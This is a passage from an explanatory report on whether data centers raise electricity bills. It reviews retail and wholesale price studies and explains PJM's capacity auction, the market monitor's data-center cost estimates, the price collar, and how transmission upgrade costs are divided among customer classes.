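The result therefore comes from small utilities and probably doesn't extend to large ones. The median data center in the study had a capacity of 10 megawatts. Running at 70 percent of capacity, it would use about 61 gigawatt-hours a year. For a utility that sells 500 gigawatt-hours at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 5 percent price increase would mean that serving the data center cost about 15 cents for each kilowatt-hour it used, which is believable if the utility had to build a substation. For a utility that sells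 ten times as much, the same increase would require a cost of about 51 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is too high to be believable.

The estimate may also reflect more than the data center's own demand. Yue and Zeng found that building permits rose by 16.1 percent after a data center opened, and new buildings need power lines too. Although they compared similar counties, they can't fully rule out that data centers were built where growth was about to raise prices anyway.

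Beer and colleagues raise both the selection problem and the small size of the data centers. Their sponsor, the Data Center Coalition, has an interest in the answer, but the objections are fair. Yue and Zeng say that the 5 percent figure is not universal and that the effect on electricity was harder to estimate than the other outcomes they studied. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* repeats the figure but notes that it applies only where the researchers could measure prices cleanly.

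Alvarez and colleagues, at the University of Chicago and Yale, try to solve the selection problem. They followed about 3,000 counties from 1995 to 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020, and measured data center activity by revenue. Their shift-share instrument combines how exposed each county was to the industry for historical reasons (the share) with how fast the industry grew elsewhere (the shift). In the May 2026 version, they multiplied a county's closeness to a long-distance fiber node by the growth of data center revenue in China, and the county's share of the country's urban college-educated population in 1980 by revenue growth in the rest of the world. Growth abroad reflects worldwide demand for computing rather than conditions in any one American county.

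They found that more data center activity raised electricity prices over all four periods. The coefficients run from 0.007 to 0.009, and they make sense only if the price is in dollars per kilowatt-hour. The average county's price change in their data is 0.038 over 25 years, which is 3.8 cents in that unit. A 3.8 percent increase would be too small, since the national average price rose by more than half over that time, from about 6.9 to 10.6 cents. The coefficient of 0.009 therefore means an increase of about 0.9 cents, or roughly 8 percent of the 2020 price, whenever data center revenue grows to 2.7 times its previous level.

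That is a large effect, but it disappears when Alvarez and colleagues compare counties only with others in the same state. The coefficient falls to 0.001, with a standard error of 0.002, so the main result comes mostly from differences between states. That result is probably too high, because counties with good fiber and many graduates are common in California and the Northeast, where prices rose for other reasons, including wildfires and costly fuel. The estimate within states is probably too low, because neighboring counties often share a utility and therefore a price.

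The revised version, distributed by the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses a different instrument, based on terrain and access points to the fiber network. Alvarez and colleagues report that this instrument doesn't predict how counties were doing before the data center boom, a kind of check the highway study lacks. They still find higher electricity prices, but the increase appears later than the effects on employment.

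### Wholesale prices near data centers

Retail prices change slowly and cover wide areas, so other researchers have studied wholesale prices. Grid operators calculate these every few minutes for thousands of points on the network. Each locational price is the sum of an energy component that is the same across the operator's system, a congestion component that rises when nearby lines are full, and a small component for power lost as heat in the wires.

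Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California (USC) compared these prices before and after data centers opened, between 2020 and 2025. A USC energy initiative that Hiatt directs published the study. *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief that Hiatt co-wrote for the National Center for Energy Analytics, summarizes the results. The center is a think tank that blames rising prices mainly on wind and solar power.

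Ryu and Hiatt compared prices at individual points on California's grid. In the year after the first data center opened at a point, congestion added $2.30 per megawatt-hour to the price there, or about 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. The average increase across all openings was $1.45 per megawatt-hour. This method can detect only congestion, because if data centers raised the energy component, the price would rise equally at every point in the state.

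Outside California, the study compared 55 larger pricing zones in about 30 states, run by PJM and the grid operators for Texas, the Midwest and the southern Plains. The total price in a zone rose by $3.44 per megawatt-hour in the year after a data center opened. The energy component rose by $5.43, so congestion and losses together fell by about $2, though neither change was statistically significant.

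The energy result is hard to interpret. At any moment, the energy component of the price is the same in every zone that an operator runs, so the estimate has to come from differences between operators or between periods, not between neighboring zones in PJM. If prices rose faster in PJM than in the southern Plains because old plants closed, and more data centers also opened in PJM, the method would attribute some of that increase to data centers. Ryu and Hiatt adjusted for the national price of natural gas, which removes one such cause but not the others. An opening can also be one small building or several large ones, so the $3.44 can't be converted into a cost per megawatt.

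They found that doubling the data center capacity in a utility's territory was associated with a 0.62 percent increase in retail prices for households, or less than $1 a month. The increase was concentrated among cooperatives and city-owned utilities, with no significant effect among private utilities, which serve 68 percent of customers. NCEA suggests that small utilities are less able to protect themselves against swings in the wholesale price, which fits with Yue and Zeng's finding of an increase where utility territories are small.

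The brief describes the retail estimates as associations, and notes that fast-growing areas could attract data centers and have rising prices for unrelated reasons. It also warns that the effects could be considerably larger in the coming years, because the grid still had adequate reserves in most of the period. The title, which tells readers not to blame the data centers, is more confident than the text.

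Bloomberg's analysis of wholesale prices has received more public attention than any of these studies. Its journalists reviewed prices at tens of thousands of locations and found that some near data centers were up to 267 percent higher than five years earlier, according to Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025). In Baltimore, the increase was 125 percent, according to the news site Futurism.

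These figures measure price changes near data centers, but not how much of the change the data centers caused. The comparison starts in 2020, when the pandemic had reduced demand and natural gas was at its cheapest in decades, so wholesale prices would have risen a lot almost everywhere. The 267 percent is also the largest increase, not a typical one. To isolate the effect of data centers, the analysis would need to compare these locations with similar ones far from any data center and account for fuel costs.

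*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) compares wholesale prices with and without demand from data centers, using a model of the country's wholesale markets that meets each hour's demand with the cheapest available power plants. It estimates that existing data centers have raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 percent on average, and by much more in regions with large clusters. Another version of the paper, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, gives 3 to 5 percent.

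A model like this avoids selection bias because it compares the same region with and without data centers. However, it measures the cost of running more expensive plants and leaves out the plants that companies built because they expected data centers, which would lower prices again. Watten and colleagues make this criticism of studies based on short-term changes in demand.

It is uncertain how much new electricity supply data centers bring. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) estimates that when the floor area of a county's data centers grows to 2.7 times its previous size, the county gains about 3 megawatts of new generating capacity. That is much less than a large data center needs, although plants elsewhere on the grid can also serve it.

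### How the findings fit together

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they measure different things.

| Study | Price | Places compared | Data end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | Household retail | States in the same region | 2024 | 3.5% lower per unit of log capacity |
| Yue and Zeng | Retail, all customers | Counties with and without a first data center | 2024 | About 5% higher where utilities are local |
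| Alvarez and colleagues | Retail, all customers | Counties with more and less exposure | 2020 | Higher, but no effect within states |
| Ryu and Hiatt, from NCEA | Wholesale | Grid points in California; 55 zones elsewhere | 2025 | $1.45 to $3.44 per MWh higher |
| Ryu and Hiatt, from NCEA | Household retail | Utilities | 2025 | 0.62% higher per doubling |
| Kay and colleagues | Wholesale | Modeled markets with and without data centers | Existing data centers | 2% to 6% higher |

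Wholesale prices can rise while retail prices stay flat or fall, because extra sales also help cover the cost of the wires. If half of the retail price is the wholesale cost of power and the other half covers fixed costs, a 2 to 6 percent increase in wholesale prices caused by data centers adds 1 to 3 percent to the retail price. But data centers used about 4.5 percent of the country's electricity in 2024, according to Watten and colleagues, and spreading the fixed costs over those sales lowers the retail price by a little more than 2 percent. The net effect is between about 1 percent lower and 1 percent higher. This calculation favors data centers by assuming that they pay the average price and need no new lines, but it shows why a national estimate of the retail effect close to zero is compatible with an increase in wholesale prices.

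Comparisons between states also miss any effect the states share. For example, two states of equal size might belong to the same wholesale market, with data centers in only one. The data centers raise the market price, adding 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in both states. In the host state, the extra sales also lower the cost of the wires by 0.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so its price falls by 0.2 cents while its neighbor's rises by 0.3. A researcher comparing the two would conclude that data centers lower prices by 0.5 cents, even though the average customer across both states pays 0.05 cents more.

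This is a particular problem for the highway study, which compares states within regions. Virginia is in PJM, but its comparison states, the Carolinas, are mostly outside it. Maryland and New Jersey are also in PJM, but the study puts them in another region, so its estimate would not include any price increases that Virginia's data centers caused there. The neighbor test could have detected such increases if the instrument had been stronger.

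Where supply is tight, data centers may well raise household costs mainly through wholesale prices, which affect every household in the market, whether or not there is a data center nearby. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models 371 announced projects in Texas and attributes 68 percent of the increase in household costs to wholesale prices and 32 percent to transmission charges.

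Finally, most of the data come from a period when the grid still had spare capacity. The highway study and the Georgia Tech study both stop in 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices reached customers. Ryu and Hiatt's wholesale data run into 2025, but locational prices cover energy, congestion and losses, not capacity payments. Even a study of locational prices in every PJM zone would therefore miss the increase in capacity prices.

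The total cost of wholesale power in PJM, including capacity, rose from $77.78 to $136.53 per megawatt-hour between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, according to E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026). This increase of nearly $59 is 17 times the increase Ryu and Hiatt estimate for a zone in the year after a data center opens. Fuel costs account for part of it, and PJM's market monitor attributes much of the rise in capacity costs to data centers.

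## How data center demand reached bills through the PJM capacity auction

Data centers can raise bills in PJM before they open, because PJM buys capacity in advance to meet forecast peak demand. Part of that cost has already taken effect. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, the capacity price in force rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day. For a customer with a load factor of 60 percent, the increase adds roughly $16 per megawatt-hour, or about a quarter of the $59 increase in PJM's wholesale costs over the same period. Energy and transmission make up the rest.

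### How the auction works

PJM normally holds its main auction three years before the delivery year, which runs from June 1 to May 31. Because of delays, it held the latest auction, for 2028/29, about 23 months ahead. The numbers in the steps below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

The process starts with a forecast of peak demand. PJM's statistical models predict each area's peak from past use, weather, economic growth, appliances and rooftop solar. Utilities then report large new customers that the models would miss. Most data center demand enters the forecast through these reports, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), by the staff of New Jersey's utility regulator. For the 2027/28 auction, the forecast peak was about 5,250 megawatts higher than the year before, and PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5,100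 of those megawatts to data centers.

PJM then sets its reserve, the capacity it needs beyond the forecast peak. The reserve must be large enough that a shortage would force PJM to cut off customers on no more than one day in ten years. PJM calculates the reserve by simulating 40,300 years of operation with a computer model that uses 31 years of weather data. For 2028/29, the required installed capacity was 20 percent above the forecast peak.

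No plant is available all the time, so PJM counts only part of its installed capacity. If adding 100 megawatts of eight-hour batteries helps the grid as much as adding 70 megawatts of a perfectly reliable plant, the batteries count as 70 megawatts of unforced capacity (UCAP). Across all types of plant, about 78 percent of installed capacity counts. Each megawatt of peak demand therefore requires 1.20 megawatts of installed capacity, which is worth 0.94 megawatts of UCAP:

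*requirement = forecast peak × 0.9401 = 165,954 × 0.9401 = 156,013 megawatts*

PJM won't buy that amount at any price. It uses a demand curve, which sets out how much it will pay for each quantity. Lahvis and colleagues describe a curve with three main points. PJM pays the maximum price if it can get only 99 percent of the requirement or less, half the maximum at 101.5 percent, and nothing at 106 percent. The maximum depends on what it costs to build a new gas turbine:

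*maximum price = 1.15 × annual cost of a new turbine − 0.75 × its expected energy earnings*

(The maximum can't fall below a fifth of the turbine's cost.)

PJM's demand curve for capacity is steep. Without the temporary price collar, the 2028/29 price would have doubled from $277 to its maximum of about $555 per megawatt-day as supply fell from 101.5 to 99 percent of the requirement, a drop of about 3,900 megawatts. If no new supply appears, each extra 1,000 megawatts of demand on that stretch, less than 1 percent of the requirement, adds about $71 to the price. Because every buyer pays the same price, that increase costs buyers as a group about $3.6 billion a year.

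Plant owners then submit offers. Nearly all existing plants must take part, so that owners can't hold capacity back to push up the price. PJM checks whether it could meet demand without a given supplier and the two largest others. If it couldn't, that supplier may offer its existing plants for no more than the cost of keeping them open, minus their expected earnings from selling energy. In the latest auction the whole region failed this test, as it nearly always does, and PJM applied the limit to all existing plants.

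PJM accepts offers from the cheapest upward until they meet the demand curve and pays every accepted plant the same price, except that an area can have a higher price if transmission lines limit how much power it can import. This used to happen often in New Jersey, but the whole region is now short of capacity, so the price is the same everywhere.

For 2028/29, PJM accepted 138,318 megawatts in the auction, and utilities that supply their own customers outside the auction committed another 10,864 megawatts. The total was 6,831 megawatts below the requirement, and accepting every offer would still have left PJM about 5,500 megawatts short. Only 525 megawatts came from new or expanded plants.

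### Prices and totals since 2024/25

| Delivery year | Price ($ per MW-day) | Price × capacity bought ($ billion) | Reserve margin obtained | Target reserve margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 28.92 | 2.2 | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | 269.92 | 14.7 | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | 329.17 | 16.1 | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | 333.44 | 16.4 | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | 325.00 | 16.4 | 14.7% | 20.0% |

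The increase in the capacity price looks largest when measured from 2024/25, because that year's price of $29 per megawatt-day was the lowest in PJM's series back to 2018/19. In 2018/19, the price was $164.77 and the total capacity cost was $10.9 billion. The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates that keeping a gas plant open cost about $130 to $150 per megawatt-day in 2025. Plants also earn money from selling energy, but the 2024/25 capacity price covered only a small part of that cost, so it would probably have risen somewhat even without data centers.

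Part of the increase in the auction total, from $2.2 billion for 2024/25 to $14.7 billion for 2025/26, came from the return of Dominion Energy's territory in Virginia. Dominion had left the auction in 2022/23 to supply its own customers.

Customers don't pay the whole $16.4 billion. PJM notes that the auction price doesn't affect demand that buyers have covered with their own plants or separate contracts. Suppose a utility needs 1,000 megawatts of UCAP and owns plants that provide 900. At $325 per megawatt-day, it owes $118.6 million a year for its customers' demand, but its plants earn $106.8 million. If regulators credit those earnings to customers, the net cost is $11.9 million. A utility that owns no plants has to pass on the full $118.6 million.

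### How the market monitor estimates the data center share

The monitor estimates the effect of data centers by rerunning the auction with the same offers and rules but without data center demand in the peak forecast. The rerun gives a new price and total cost, and the monitor attributes the difference between the actual total and the new one to data centers.

For 2025/26 that amount was $9.33 billion, which S&P Global (2026) also cites. The other amounts below come from Utility Dive or follow from the percentages that Lahvis and colleagues report.

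| Delivery year | Actual total ($ billion) | Rerun without data centers ($ billion) | Difference ($ billion) | Increase over the rerun | Share of the actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 14.7 | 5.4 | 9.3 | 174% | 64% |
| 2026/27 | 16.1 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 82% | 45% |
| 2027/28 | 16.4 | 9.9 | 6.5 | 66% | 40% |
| 2028/29 | 16.4 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 62% | 38% |

People often confuse the last two columns, which show the same dollars as an increase over the rerun, which can exceed 100 percent, and as a share of what buyers actually paid. For 2025/26, data centers raised the total by 174 percent and accounted for 64 percent of the resulting total.

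The differences add up to $23.1 billion over the first three auctions and $29.4 billion over all four, or 46 percent of the $63.6 billion total. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, gave the 2028/29 figure to Utility Dive within days of the auction, before the monitor published its full analysis.

Most of this cost comes from data centers that didn't exist yet. Data centers that could open by the start of the 2027/28 delivery year account for about $6.2 billion of that year's $6.5 billion, according to Utility Dive. Over the first three auctions, forecast data centers account for $21.3 billion of the $23.1 billion.

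The amount of capacity bought is nearly the same in the actual auctions and the reruns. For 2026/27, data centers raised total capacity payments by 82 percent but the amount of capacity bought by only 0.7 percent. Almost all the extra money went to plants that PJM would have paid anyway.

PJM's price collar, a temporary ceiling and floor in effect since 2026/27, reduces the estimated data center share, so its fall from 64 to 38 percent doesn't mean data centers matter less. The ceiling lowers the actual total, and the floor most likely raises the total in the rerun without data centers. According to Lahvis and colleagues, data centers would have raised the 2026/27 total by 278 percent without the collar. Since the monitor puts the uncollared total at about $19.3 billion, the total without data centers would have been about $5.1 billion, a difference of about $14.2 billion, compared with $7.3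 billion with the collar.

The reruns remove data centers from one auction and leave everything else unchanged, so they estimate how much data centers raised the price given the power plants that existed. The increase is probably smaller when compared with a world where data center demand never grew. In that world, capacity prices would probably have stayed low for longer and owners would have closed more old plants, which would eventually have pushed the price back up.

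The differences also include what data centers pay for their own capacity. Egan (2026), in *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*, quotes Bowring as saying that the cost falls on all customers and that data centers aren't paying it themselves. That is too strong, because a data center that is running pays for capacity like any other customer. If data centers made up a tenth of peak demand in 2028/29, they would pay about $1.6 billion of the $16.4 billion. Other customers would pay the remaining $14.8 billion, which is $4.7 billion more than the $10.1 billion in the rerun, not $6.3 billion more. But if the data centers don't open, other customers have to pay for the capacity that PJM bought for them.

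### Other causes of the price increase

Data center demand and PJM's method of counting capacity both changed between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2025/26. PJM had discounted each conventional plant's capacity according to how often the plant broke down. After many gas plants failed during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, PJM adopted a method based on how much each type of plant helps in the hours when a simulated grid is most likely to run short. For 2025/26, owners offered 11 percent more installed capacity than the year before, partly because Dominion had returned to the auction, but it counted as 9 percent less UCAP. The new method also lowered the requirement, so these figures don't show how much it tightened the market.

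PJM limited gas plants' capacity ratings to their summer output, even though turbines produce more power in cold, dense air and much of the shortage risk in PJM's model is now in winter. Higher winter ratings would have added supply without new plants.

Some existing plants were also missing from the auction. PJM pays certain plants to stay open because the local grid still needs them, even though their owners have asked to close them. It left some of these plants out of the 2025/26 supply. Wind farms, solar farms and batteries didn't have to make offers until PJM changed the rule in 2025.

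The monitor has studied these issues the same way it studied data centers. Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024) is part of a series that reruns the auction with particular rules or inputs changed. The resulting effects can't be added together as shares of the increase, because the causes make each other worse.

In a hypothetical market with 3,000 megawatts more capacity than it needs, the capacity price is close to zero. Data centers then add 3,000 megawatts of demand, and a rule change removes 3,000 megawatts of supply. Either change alone would use up the surplus without raising the price. Together they leave the market 3,000 megawatts short, and at $71 for each 1,000 megawatts the price rises by $213. Rerunning the auction without either one of the changes brings the price back to zero, so each change seems to have caused the entire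 increase. Both reruns are correct, even though the two effects add up to 200 percent of the increase.

This helps explain why another estimate is lower than the monitor's. Beer and colleagues, whose sponsor represents data center companies, attribute about half of the 2025/26 price increase to load growth, mainly from data centers, and the other half to changes such as new market rules and plant closures. The monitor's $9.3 billion is about three-quarters of that year's increase in the auction total. An analysis that divides the whole increase among its causes has to split the overlap between their effects, while the monitor's rerun assigns all of the overlap to data centers.

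PJM (2024) objected to the monitor's criticism of its rules and said the auction would have cleared at the maximum price across the whole region under the changes the monitor had recommended less than a year earlier. PJM didn't dispute that its rules affect the price, but its reply shows how much the result of a rerun depends on which alternative rules the rerun uses.

A more recent criticism concerns the model that sets the reserve requirement. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros spent six months reconstructing it for *Full of Cold Air* (2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They estimate that the model's errors cost PJM's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and they mainly blame the auction's design, not data centers. The consultancy E3, where Beer and colleagues work, reviewed the model for PJM in 2025 and judged it generally reasonable, with some room for improvement.

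PJM and the monitor disagree about how much weight to give the plant failures of 2014 and 2022. The monitor argues that they may no longer be a good guide, because PJM now starts plants earlier when it expects severe weather. PJM says there isn't enough evidence that the problem is fixed. If the monitor is right, the requirement is too high and customers are paying for reserves they don't need.

The rule changes explain the first jump in price better than the later ones. For 2026/27, the installed capacity that owners didn't offer, or that PJM excused, fell from about 9,800 to 2,000 megawatts, yet the price would still have reached $388.57 without the price collar. For 2027/28, nearly all the growth in the forecast came from data centers, and PJM was more than 6,500 megawatts short. Better accounting could have reduced that shortage. But the same errors would have cost customers much less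 if PJM still had plenty of spare capacity, and data centers are the main reason it doesn't.

When PJM gives the average plant more credit, its capacity requirement rises too, which offsets much of the gain. PJM gave gas plants more credit for 2028/29, partly because plants had performed better in recent winters. Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard* puts the gain at about 2,800 megawatts. But the requirement rose by 3,613 megawatts, of which only about 1,300 came from higher demand, and the shortfall got slightly worse.

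### The price collar

The price collar resulted from a complaint that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed in December 2024 with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets. PJM and Shapiro settled, and FERC approved a ceiling of about $325 per megawatt-day and a floor of about $175 for the 2026/27 and 2027/28 auctions. In April 2026 FERC extended the collar to 2028/29 and 2029/30.

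All three auctions under the collar so far have cleared at the ceiling. The price moved from $329.17 to $333.44 to $325.00 only because PJM recalculated the ceiling for each auction. FERC set the ceiling at $256.75 per megawatt-day of installed capacity, and PJM divides this by the share of a new gas turbine's capacity that counts, which was 78 percent for 2026/27, 77 percent for 2027/28 and 79 percent for 2028/29.

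PJM simulates each auction without the collar:

| Delivery year | Simulated price without the collar ($ per MW-day) | Estimated saving ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | 388.57 | 3.2 |
| 2027/28 | 529.80 (Dominion's area: 542.83) | 9.9 |
| 2028/29 | 554.72 (northern Illinois: 776.69) | 13.3 |

The market monitor estimated the first two savings, and PJM estimated the third. Without the collar, the 2028/29 total would have been $29.7 billion. The 2027/28 total would have been $26.3 billion instead of $16.4 billion, an increase of 60 percent. Utility Dive reports the increase as 38 percent, but that is the $9.9 billion saving as a share of the $26.3 billion.

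Shapiro's office claims larger savings of $18.2 billion for the first two auctions and about $45 billion, or $800 per household, for all four. The monitor's estimate of $13.1 billion for the first two is probably more reliable because it uses plant owners' actual offers.

Even the lower estimates assume that owners would have made the same offers without the collar, which PJM says it can't know. In the simulation for 2028/29, customers would pay $13.3 billion more without the collar and get only 77 more megawatts. In that delivery year, the collar therefore saves customers money that would otherwise have gone to owners of existing plants, and barely reduces reliability. The simulation doesn't show whether the collar also discourages companies from building plants for later years.

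The collar covers one more auction, for 2029/30, which PJM plans to hold in December 2026. In July, PJM's board proposed excluding new data centers from that auction if they haven't brought their own supply, unless PJM had already counted them in the 2028/29 forecast. The auction would still include the demand that left the last one 6,800 megawatts short, so the price is likely to reach the ceiling again.

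In November, the market monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to go further and postpone the auction until it removes data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). They argue that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily and would threaten reliability.

### From the auction price to a bill

The charge for capacity depends on how much a customer uses at peak times, so turning it into a price per kilowatt-hour takes two steps. At the 2028/29 price, a customer who uses 1 megawatt at the peak costs:

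*$325 × 365 days × 0.9401 = about $111,500 a year*

With a load factor of 60 percent, that customer uses 5,256 megawatt-hours a year:

*$111,500 / 5,256 = about $21 per megawatt-hour, or 2.1 cents per kilowatt-hour*

At the 2024/25 price of $28.92, the same calculation gives about 0.2 cents. The increase of 1.9 cents is about 11 percent of the 17.3 cents per kilowatt-hour that the average American household paid in 2025. If data centers account for 38 percent of the 2028/29 total, their share of the 2.1 cents is about 0.8 cents, or about $80 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours.

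Households usually have a lower load factor than the grid. A household with a load factor of 40 percent pays 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for capacity, twice what a data center with a load factor of 80 percent pays.

The calculation is roughly consistent with an energy company's estimate, quoted by Utility Dive, that the monthly capacity charge for a 10-megawatt industrial customer will rise from about $6,000 in 2024 to $70,000 in 2028. The formula gives $93,000 for a customer that uses all 10 megawatts at the peak, so the estimate fits a customer that uses about 7.5 megawatts then. Because the last two auctions cleared at nearly the same price, bills should change little when the 2028/29 delivery year begins.

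Capacity is still a minority of wholesale costs. A PJM spokesman told Egan that it has made up 8 to 15 percent of them in the past. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's wholesale costs reached $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 that the monitor had covered by August, up 46 percent, and that data center load accounted for 9 percent of them, or about $5.1 billion. If that period is January to June, the reruns imply about $4.5 billion for capacity alone, which is consistent with that total. Data centers' share of all wholesale costs is much smaller than their share of capacity costs.

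### Why bills differ between states

New Jersey is fully exposed to the auction because its utilities don't own power plants and the companies that supply its customers buy nearly all their capacity from PJM. According to Lahvis and colleagues, the state's average electricity bill rose by 17 to 20 percent between 2024 and 2025, partly because of capacity prices.

New Jersey already paid more for capacity than most of PJM in 2024/25, at $53.31 per megawatt-day, because of limited transmission. The increase to $269.92 adds 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour at a load factor of 60 percent and 2.1 cents at 40 percent. That is 8 to 12 percent of the average US household price, so capacity may explain about half of the increase in the state's household electricity prices.

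In Virginia and West Virginia, where the main utilities own power plants, the capacity auction's effect on customers depends on how much capacity the utility lacks and on whether the state commission passes the plants' earnings back to customers. A utility's costs can still rise if it is short of capacity or has to build for new data centers.

Two states with the same exposure to capacity prices can see their bills rise in different years because their suppliers' contracts expire at different times. State commissions also decide how to divide the cost among households, businesses and data centers.

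These differences make a regional average hard to interpret. Egan reports that retail prices in PJM rose about 49 percent over five years, compared with about 33 percent nationally. The high capacity prices applied only from June 2025, so they can't explain most of that gap.

### The Midwest and Texas

MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and part of the South, also runs a capacity auction, but it sets a separate price for each season, so a summer shortage doesn't raise the price for the whole year. PJM sets one annual price, although it notes that an independent study recommended separate summer and winter auctions. The bigger difference is that most MISO states are vertically integrated, so utilities already own much of the capacity they need, and a high auction price mainly affects utilities that don't.

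Texas has no capacity auction. Plant owners there earn money by selling energy and services that keep the grid stable, and they rely on very high energy prices in the few hours when supply is short. Beer and colleagues note that the state's demand has grown quickly without an unusually large increase in retail prices so far.

Texas and PJM also treat forecasts differently. If a Texas forecast includes 5,000 megawatts of new data centers that never open, traders may bid up contracts for future power for a while, but the grid operator does not buy capacity for them. In PJM, the same forecast raises the capacity requirement, and customers pay a higher price on all their capacity for the year.

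## Who pays for the new lines and substations

When a data center needs its own line and substation, regulators decide whether its owner pays for them or the utility adds the cost to all its customers' rates. Many of these connections cost $25 million to $100 million each, according to *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists. The Union, an advocacy group, argues that utilities are passing the cost on to all their customers. Studies funded by data center companies conclude that the companies pay more than it costs to serve them.

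### From a connection request to a bill

A data center of 100 megawatts or more usually connects directly to the high-voltage transmission grid. The utility designs the connection, and in PJM it presents the design at a monthly planning meeting, although PJM doesn't have to approve it. Unless the customer pays up front, the utility adds the cost to its transmission rate, which FERC oversees.

A utility's own territory bears the whole cost of a local project, such as a line to one customer. For regional lines, PJM divides half the cost among all its utilities by their share of demand, and the other half according to a computer simulation of who benefits. In December 2023, PJM approved $5 billion of regional lines, which it attributed to power plant closures and to data center growth, mainly in Virginia. Virginia's utilities are paying about half of that and Maryland's about a tenth, according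 to *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), a paper from Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative.

State commissions have to let utilities recover the transmission costs that FERC approves, but each commission decides how to divide them among classes of customers, such as households, businesses and factories. It does this in a rate case, the hearing where it also sets the utility's revenue requirement. The guiding principle is cost causation, that each class should pay the costs it creates, but commissions apply it in different ways. If a commission divides transmission costs by energy use, a class that uses 40 percent of the kilowatt-hours pays 40 percent of the costs. If it divides them by peak demand, each class pays according to its share of demand when the grid is busiest, and households usually pay more.

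Households pay an average of 66 percent of transmission costs at Maryland's three private utilities. At that rate, Maryland households would pay about $330 million of the $5 billion, plus the utilities' return on the investment.

### A $100 million upgrade

The utility in the earlier example sells 10 TWh a year. Households buy 4 TWh at a load factor of 40 percent and businesses buy 6 TWh at 60 percent, so each group accounts for about 1,140 megawatts of the peak. The utility's transmission system costs $150 million a year.

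A data center then adds 1 TWh of annual demand at a load factor of 80 percent, which means a peak of about 143 megawatts, and connecting it requires a $100 million upgrade. The upgrade costs $12 million in the first year, made up of an 8 percent return, 2.5 percent for depreciation over 40 years, and 1.5 percent for taxes and upkeep. The table shows what each group pays for transmission in that year, in millions of dollars.

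| Case | Costs divided by | Data center | Households | Other businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data center, no upgrade | Energy | 0 | 60.0 | 90.0 |
| | Peak | 0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Data center pays for the upgrade and a share of the old system | Energy | 25.6 | 54.5 | 81.8 |
| | Peak | 20.8 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| All customers share the upgrade | Energy | 14.7 | 58.9 | 88.4 |
| | Peak | 9.5 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
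| Utility builds the upgrade, but the data center never opens | Energy | 0 | 64.8 | 97.2 |
| | Peak | 0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |

Households pay $4.4 million to $5.6 million a year more if they share the cost of the upgrade than if the data center pays for it. But compared with having no data center, they pay $1.1 million less if the commission divides costs by energy use and $1.2 million more if it divides them by peak demand. The data center pays less under the peak method because it has a high load factor.

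Under the peak method, the data center could even reduce its share to nothing by running its backup generators during the peak hour. Households would then pay $81 million, as if the data center had never opened. Martin and Peskoe warn about this tactic but acknowledge that cutting demand at the peak saves everyone money if the utility can plan for it and build less. If the utility has already built for the data center's full demand, the cut only shifts costs among customers.

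For a regional line that cost the same, the utility in the example would pay about $90,000 of the $6 million a year that PJM divides by demand, because it has about 1.5 percent of PJM's peak demand. Other utilities would pay the rest.

### The case that households pay for data centers

Most customers pay a standard rate for their class, but some very large ones negotiate a special contract with the utility, and the state commission usually has to approve it. If the contract price doesn't cover the cost of serving the customer, the utility will try to collect the difference from its other customers in its next rate case.

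Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 proceedings about special contracts with data centers. They found that commissions often approved the contracts in short orders with little analysis, and routinely let utilities keep the terms secret. Few outsiders took part, since contesting a contract is expensive and each customer has little to gain. Some states don't require a contract to cover the cost of serving the customer. Kansas lets regulators weigh jobs and tax revenue, and Mississippi has taken away its commission's authority to review contracts between utilities and data centers.

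Martin and Peskoe's clearest evidence of a utility deliberately shifting costs comes from Duke Energy, which offered a customer a $325 million discount to keep it from switching to a rival. Internal documents, revealed only because the rival sued, described a plan to recover the money from other customers. The customer was a nonprofit utility, not a data center, so the case shows that utilities have the incentive and the means to shift costs, but not how often they do so for data centers. Secrecy prevents outsiders from measuring that. Martin and Peskoe concede that a utility could also overcharge a data center, though they doubt that overcharging would attract many data centers.

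Commissions sometimes reject discounted contracts. Kentucky's commission allows discounts only when a utility has spare generating capacity and the price exceeds the marginal cost, or the extra cost of serving that customer. It rejected a contract with a cryptocurrency company because it did not believe the utility's forecasts of market and transmission prices. The state's attorney general, industrial customers and environmental groups had all challenged the contract.

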